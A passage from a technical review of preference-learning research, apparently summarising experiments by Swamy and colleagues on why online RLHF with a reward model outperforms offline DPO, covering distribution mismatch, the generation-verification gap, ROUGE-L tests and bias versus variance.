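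This result is puzzling, because neither fitting a reward model nor sampling from the policy adds any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove, much as Shi and colleagues did, that the two methods agree when both models can express the same functions. They then test several explanations for the gap.

Extra prompts do not explain the difference, since nearly tripling their number for the online method barely changed the win rate. A larger reward model also seems unnecessary, because one much smaller than the policy selected responses about as well as one the same size as the policy.

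A mismatch between the policy and the data explains part of the gap. In one experiment, the starting policy generated all the pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. Online and offline DPO then did about equally well from that policy. But offline DPO moved the policy away from the one that had generated the pairs, and running online DPO from this new policy improved it.

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation close to that of Shi and colleagues, which is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Starting with a reward model restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. In support of this, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices better than a model whose reward had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worse still. The differences appeared on data like the training data, so extrapolation to unfamiliar responses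 is not the only cause.

Two further experiments made judging a summary no easier than writing one. In the first, summaries had only two words, and the online method gained about one percentage point at most. Very short answers also leave the policy less room to move away from the data, which would reduce the gain for a different reason. The second experiment used normal-length summaries and replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A judge would then have to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The online method gained nothing in this experiment either, so length alone cannot explain the pattern.

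The experiment most relevant to bias and variance changes the number of comparisons. If DPO's disadvantage came from variance, it should shrink as the data grow, whereas a bias from the policy's limits would remain. When Swamy and colleagues trained on larger fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. This looks like bias, but they expect the gap to close eventually and argue that the dataset is still too small. Repeating the runs with three random seeds does not show which explanation is right, because a seed changes the training but not the human comparisons. Measuring the variance that the bandit theory describes would require many separately collected sets of comparisons, with a policy trained on each. This is easy in simulations like those of Bhargava and colleagues, but for language models it would multiply the cost of labelling.
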